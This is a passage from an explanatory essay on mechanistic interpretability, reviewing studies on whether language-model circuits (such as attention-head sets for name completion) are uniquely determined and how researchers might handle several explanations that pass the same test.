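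This makes the main result much more credible, though two mechanisms in so small a model are probably easier to separate than any in a large one. The circuits also aren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the more common words, but those from the more common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the study on matching verbs to subjects, the gap was reversed in four of the five models. Their method couldn't detect specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component.

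The study also shows that a circuit's measured accuracy depends on whether the boundary is drawn around components or connections. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including connections that the search had removed. For the core common to all five conditions, this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 points. The core therefore looked nearly complete in some models, although testing it with only its own connections showed that much was missing.

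### Two heads or three

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) report results that at first seem to support the opposite conclusion. They also used the name-completion task, with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether John or Mary gives the drink, so the correct final word is "Mary" in one and "John" in the other. They copied the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last word from one prompt to the other. The set succeeds on a pair if the model then ranks the answer to the prompt the outputs came from above the original answer. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds on more than 90% of pairs.

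They measured this in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random training seed. All six do the task with about 99% accuracy or better. For three of the models, the table gives the success rate of the best set of each size, chosen from the 14 heads with the largest individual effects.

| Model | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads |
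|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 98.2% |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 100% |

GPT-2 small therefore needs three heads, and each of the five seed models needs two. For each seed model, He and colleagues then tested all 10,296 possible pairs of heads, and exactly one pair passed.

This is the best evidence here that a reasonable standard can single out one answer in a language model. The result differs from the one for XOR partly because the standard is stricter. Méloux and colleagues accepted perfect circuits of many sizes, whereas He and colleagues accepted only the smallest set and counted whole attention heads instead of single neurons and connections. Larger sets that include the selected pair can also succeed, and the criterion excludes them only because of their size.

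The winning pair isn't the whole mechanism, either. In GPT-2 small, the three heads that pass are mostly earlier heads, whose role in the published circuit is to steer later heads away from the repeated name. They are not the same three heads that Gong and colleagues removed in the experiment described earlier, which write the name to the output. Both groups matter to the same behaviour, but one test identifies the heads that carry the choice between names and the other identifies those that write the answer.

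He and colleagues also ran live tests on seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they recorded a claim of the form "some set of at most k heads is enough" and predicted how many interventions they would need to establish it. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying any given one. Certifying such a claim requires only one set that works, so it doesn't rule out other sets that work too. They also certified 118 claims that no smaller set was enough, which let them determine the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

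Their method addresses a different weakness in circuit research. Researchers often estimate a circuit's success from too few prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, judging it directly from the results on 100 prompts led to the wrong conclusion 38% of the time. Claims close to the threshold take many more interventions to settle. In the model with seed 81, where the best pair is well above 90%, certifying that two heads are enough took a median of 391 interventions. For seed 343, where the best pair is barely above 90%, the median was 72,728.

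### One network or several

These models differ from one another, but each may still have a unique division. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch keep time by different mechanisms, and each may have only one correct list of parts. When He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks on one task, all were perfectly accurate, but ten needed two neurons to carry the relevant information, nineteen needed three and one needed four. This is good evidence that behaviour doesn't determine mechanism, but it is no evidence that a particular network's mechanism is indeterminate.

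Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found many explanations of the same trained network, and Makou and colleagues found different circuits for one task in the same model. Only results like these cast doubt on the claim that a network has one correct division.

Some differences between networks are also smaller than they look. The winning pairs in the five seed models have different head numbers, such as 4 and 10 in one model and 0 and 7 in another, but the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Every winning pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. The five models may well have learned much the same arrangement, though matching layers alone doesn't show that the heads do the same jobs.

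The choice of threshold can also create a difference in circuit size. If the standard is 95% instead of 90%, two of the five seed models need three heads. In another model, the circuit size at the 95% standard went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task hardly changed. The size changed because the best pair's success rate fell from 95.8% to about 94% and then rose to 96.3%. Calling this a change of circuit would be misleading unless something else about the computation had also changed.

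### What to do when several explanations pass

One response is to accept any useful circuit instead of requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics said a method for finding subspaces could mislead researchers by activating normally dormant pathways. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that people could still use the resulting explanations to predict and control the model.

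Whether this is good enough depends on the use. Removing any of Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits left the model with an accuracy of at most 0.44%, so someone who only wants to stop the copying could remove any circuit found in that model. But a single circuit isn't enough to tell whether a particular connection matters, because in the largest model only 21 to 27% of a band's connections turned up in all three searches. In the XOR example with spares, someone relying on a circuit that leaves out the spares would wrongly conclude that losing one neuron would break the network.

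Treating the whole set of successful circuits as the finding is often better than choosing one. Makou and colleagues recommend searching at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results. Similarly, if we compare many high-scoring divisions of the ring, the cliques stay whole however the program pairs them. A realist can say that the shared structure belongs to the network and the rest reflects the search, without having to defend every connection in a single circuit.

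The approach works less well when the successful explanations have little in common. If two of them attribute different algorithms to a network, a majority vote between their parts may not produce an explanation. It is also hard to know whether a few searches with one program have found a fair sample of the successful explanations. Yavuz found that some models have disjoint groups of neurons that can each change an answer. Such groups would be a particular problem because their intersection is empty.

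Before calling two explanations equivalent, researchers should check whether they predict different results for any intervention. The opposite labellings of the two counting neurons agreed on every ordinary input, but changing the neurons separately showed that both labellings were wrong. If two explanations agree about every possible intervention once we translate between them, as with the two algorithms that Geiger and colleagues describe, it is less clear that they are rivals. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

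Researchers who still want one answer can add criteria. Choosing the smallest set worked for pairs of heads in the five seed models, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that we should reject a quite different explanation just because it contains one extra neuron. A more promising criterion, which they take from causal abstraction, requires an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out as well as those it includes. This would count against a circuit that ignores the spares, because they affect what happens when a neuron fails. It would probably favour larger, less tidy explanations.

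An added criterion also needs support beyond the fact that it produces a unique answer. A multiplier of 2 makes Q recover the cliques in a ring of 30, but we chose it because we could already see the cliques, and it fails in a longer ring. Researchers could guard against this by choosing the criterion on networks whose mechanisms they have confirmed separately, as in the task with two rules, and then applying it unchanged to networks they don't yet understand. They could also vary the criterion slightly to see whether the answer changes. In the model with seed 81, only one pair of heads passes at 90%, and it still passes at 97%, so a modest disagreement about the threshold wouldn't matter. With seed 343, the pair that passes at 90% fails at 91%.
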